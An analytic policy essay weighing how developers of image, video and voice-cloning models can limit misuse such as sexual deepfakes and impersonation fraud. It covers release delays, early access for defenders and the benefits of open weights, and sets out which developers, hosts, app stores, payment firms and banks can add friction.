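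Testing before release helps only if the developer checks for the relevant misuse. Stability AI ran a beta test before it released Stable Diffusion, but reportedly did not use the beta to check for sexual images of real people.

### When a similar model is already public

Kamachee and colleagues reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, which holds that safeguards achieve nothing once a competitor has published a similar model without them. A developer making this argument could say that anyone who wants to make sexual videos can use Wan, so carefully filtering a new model would only disappoint its users.

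They reply, as they do about incomplete takedowns, that friction reduces harm even when determined people can get around it. If the newest and most convenient models refuse, some unskilled teenagers will not look for an older one. The piracy research behind this argument is suggestive at best.

Kamachee and colleagues also argue that early choices have lasting effects. LAION-5B, a public collection of images used to train AI models, appeared in March 2022. In December 2023 a researcher found that it contained images of child sexual abuse, and a cleaned version followed in August 2024. By then developers had trained many models on the original, including versions of Stable Diffusion that people still use.

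This history gives developers of new kinds of models a strong reason to be careful. For still images, it partly supports the opposing argument, because no later developer can undo the release of the early versions of Stable Diffusion.

Developers can also use each other's inaction as an excuse. If ten developers each decline to filter their data because the other nine have not, the public never gets a well-protected model that is as good as the unprotected ones. Users rarely reward the developer who goes first, as the fate of Stable Diffusion 2.x suggests. A legal duty could remove that disadvantage within one country. Kamachee and colleagues cite an Arkansas law of April 2025 that lets the state sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the generator lacked reasonable safeguards.

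### Whom early access protects

Giving defenders early access is well suited to software flaws. Tse and colleagues give the example of GLM-5.3, a language model that Z.AI released in August 2026. Z.AI cited the risk that people would use the model for harm as well as good. It let vetted security partners examine the model first, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This sequence comes from Z.AI's own account, which does not include how many problems the partners found.

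The reasoning is still sound, because defenders who get such a model a month early can fix some flaws before attackers look for them. Individuals also benefit when they install the updates.

Early access to a generative model can help some people only if somebody else uses it on their behalf, because they have nothing they could repair before the public release. If a woman whose grandson's voice is on social media got access to a voice cloner a month before the public, she would learn that a stranger could imitate him, which she could also learn from a newspaper article. A student cannot make it impossible to turn her existing photographs into fake nudes.

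Several organisations could use early access to a new model to prepare for its misuse. A maker of detection software could train it on samples from the model, since detectors often do worse on output from systems that were not in their training data. A telephone company could test whether it can recognise cloned voices during calls, and a hosting platform could prepare to identify altered versions of the model. The developer would not have to publish any weights for this. It could give detector makers thousands of sample recordings without sharing the model.

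Protecting an institution does not necessarily protect its customers. If a bank uses early access to a model to improve the software that checks callers' voices, a criminal can still ring a customer and pose as her grandson. A programme that invited only banks and security companies could push criminals towards individuals, even if it worked as planned. Developers could reduce that risk by including telephone companies, victims' charities and helplines, and by asking each participant whom its new defence would protect.

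### What a delay could buy

Delaying a release prevents some harm because people cannot misuse a model they do not have. It prevents more if somebody uses the time to prepare.

Suppose that a new video model would lead to 200 additional victims a month, and that hosting platforms need six months to build a shared system that would spare 40 per cent of them. If the developer publishes at once and the platforms begin work that day, 200 people a month are harmed for six months and 120 a month after that. Over the first two years of use, that makes 3,360 victims:

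(6 × 200) + (18 × 120) = 3,360

If the developer waits six months and the platforms finish their system in that time, the number over the first two years of use is 2,880:

24 × 120 = 2,880

The preparation spares 480 people. If the platforms did nothing until publication, the delay would only postpone the harm to the same 3,360 people by six months. The figures are invented and hold only if no competitor publishes a similar model in the meantime. If one did after a month, the platforms would have had one month's warning instead of six.

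Defences that help individuals tend to take a long time to set up. A software company can often repair a flaw within weeks, but American platforms had a year to prepare for their duty to remove intimate images within 48 hours. Refund rules and bank warnings take even longer if legislators or regulators have to agree on them first. A pause of a few weeks can be long enough to improve a detector, but is unlikely to be long enough to build a working removal system.

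Most of these defences also do not require access to the new model. Banks could delay suspicious payments, and platforms could share digital fingerprints of known abusive files, whether or not the developer waited. When OpenAI held back Voice Engine, it called for banks to phase out voice checks, and for public education, policies to protect people's voices, and better ways of tracing recordings to their source. It could not compel anyone to act. A delay therefore protects individuals only weakly if no named organisation is responsible for using it. A developer could publish a list of the defences it was waiting for, with a date for each, so that outsiders could see whether the time was being used well.

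### Who gets the benefits of openness

Delaying or restricting a release also harms people, although they are harder to identify. Kapoor and colleagues attribute five main benefits to open models: more people can decide how a model should behave, more companies can compete, developers can build a wider range of products, science moves faster, and outsiders can inspect how models work.

Researchers receive several of these benefits directly. Much of the work on making models resist tampering depends on access to weights, as did the German university's phishing experiment. Kapoor and colleagues note, however, that tracing the source of a model's biases also requires its training data, which developers often keep private.

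Companies also benefit from open release. A small firm can adapt an open model instead of renting one from a competitor, and its customers may pay less. Hospitals and banks can run open models on their own computers to process confidential records. Tse and colleagues add that speakers of less common languages can adapt a model to their language when its developer had no commercial reason to do so.

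Some benefits go to people in great need. OpenAI's partners used Voice Engine to restore the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour, working from a video she had recorded for a school project. With a small open model, a family could do the same at home without a company's approval. OpenAI's current consent rule is a sensible guard against impersonation, but it could exclude patients like her, who may be unable to read the required sentence aloud.

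Open release benefits far more people than just the developers, and probably more people than its misuse harms. But the people who benefit are mostly not the people who are harmed. A cheaper app does not compensate a woman whose classmates have seen a fake nude of her, and nobody who benefits from the model has to pay her anything. A developer may be right that the total benefits exceed the total harm and still be asking a few people to bear a heavy loss for everyone else's benefit.

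Developers deciding what to release can ask which of a model's benefits depend on its dangerous ability. A video model can serve scientists, animators and small firms without being trained on pornography, although adults who want to make lawful sexual material would find it less useful. Kyutai's first speech model kept nearly all the advantages of openness without letting users clone strangers' voices. Narrow restrictions like these deserve more attention than the choice between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

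### Developers, hosts, apps and payment firms

Developers are not the only ones who can add friction, and some of the others can act long after a release.

| Who acts | When | What they can reach | The usual way round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Before publication | Every later use of the new model | Older or competing models |
| Hosting platform | At any time | Adapters and altered models | Archives and saved copies |
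| App maker or app store | While people rely on the app | Users with no technical skill | Another app |
| Card company or payment processor | While a site needs income | Sites and apps that charge | Free forums; cryptocurrency |
| Bank | Before a payment leaves | Fraud, whatever tool the criminal used | Payments by other routes |

Banks are in the best position to prevent voice impersonation fraud, because delaying a payment works whether the caller used an open model, used a closed one or imitated the voice unaided. A developer that withholds a voice cloner affects only one of many tools, but its decision still matters in countries where banks have little reason to protect customers who approve a payment themselves.

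No institution does for sexual images what banks do for fraud, so developers and hosts matter more. A developer can make a new model inconvenient to abuse, but it relies on hosts to remove the adapters and altered versions that people upload to defeat its safeguards. Hosts cannot delete a general model that thousands of people use legitimately just because it is also good at making nudes, so they rely on the developer to build safeguards into it.

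Hosts have often been slow to act. In 2023 an American campaign group, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, reported that the software site GitHub was hosting several projects for making sexual deepfakes, one of which linked to MrDeepFakes. Tse and colleagues point out that restrictions on an original model often disappear when somebody uploads an altered version, so a host that relies on what uploaders write will miss many of those restrictions. Hosts could ask for proof of identity from people who upload or download models made for cloning, but one host's check probably achieves little if the same files are freely available elsewhere, as with the copied Kyutai files.

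App stores and payment companies can act faster, because an app without customers or income soon closes. Payment processors had some of this influence over Civitai before it banned models of real people. But payment companies may find it simplest to cut off all sexual content, including what consenting adults make of themselves, and they have no influence over a forum where people make fake nudes for free.
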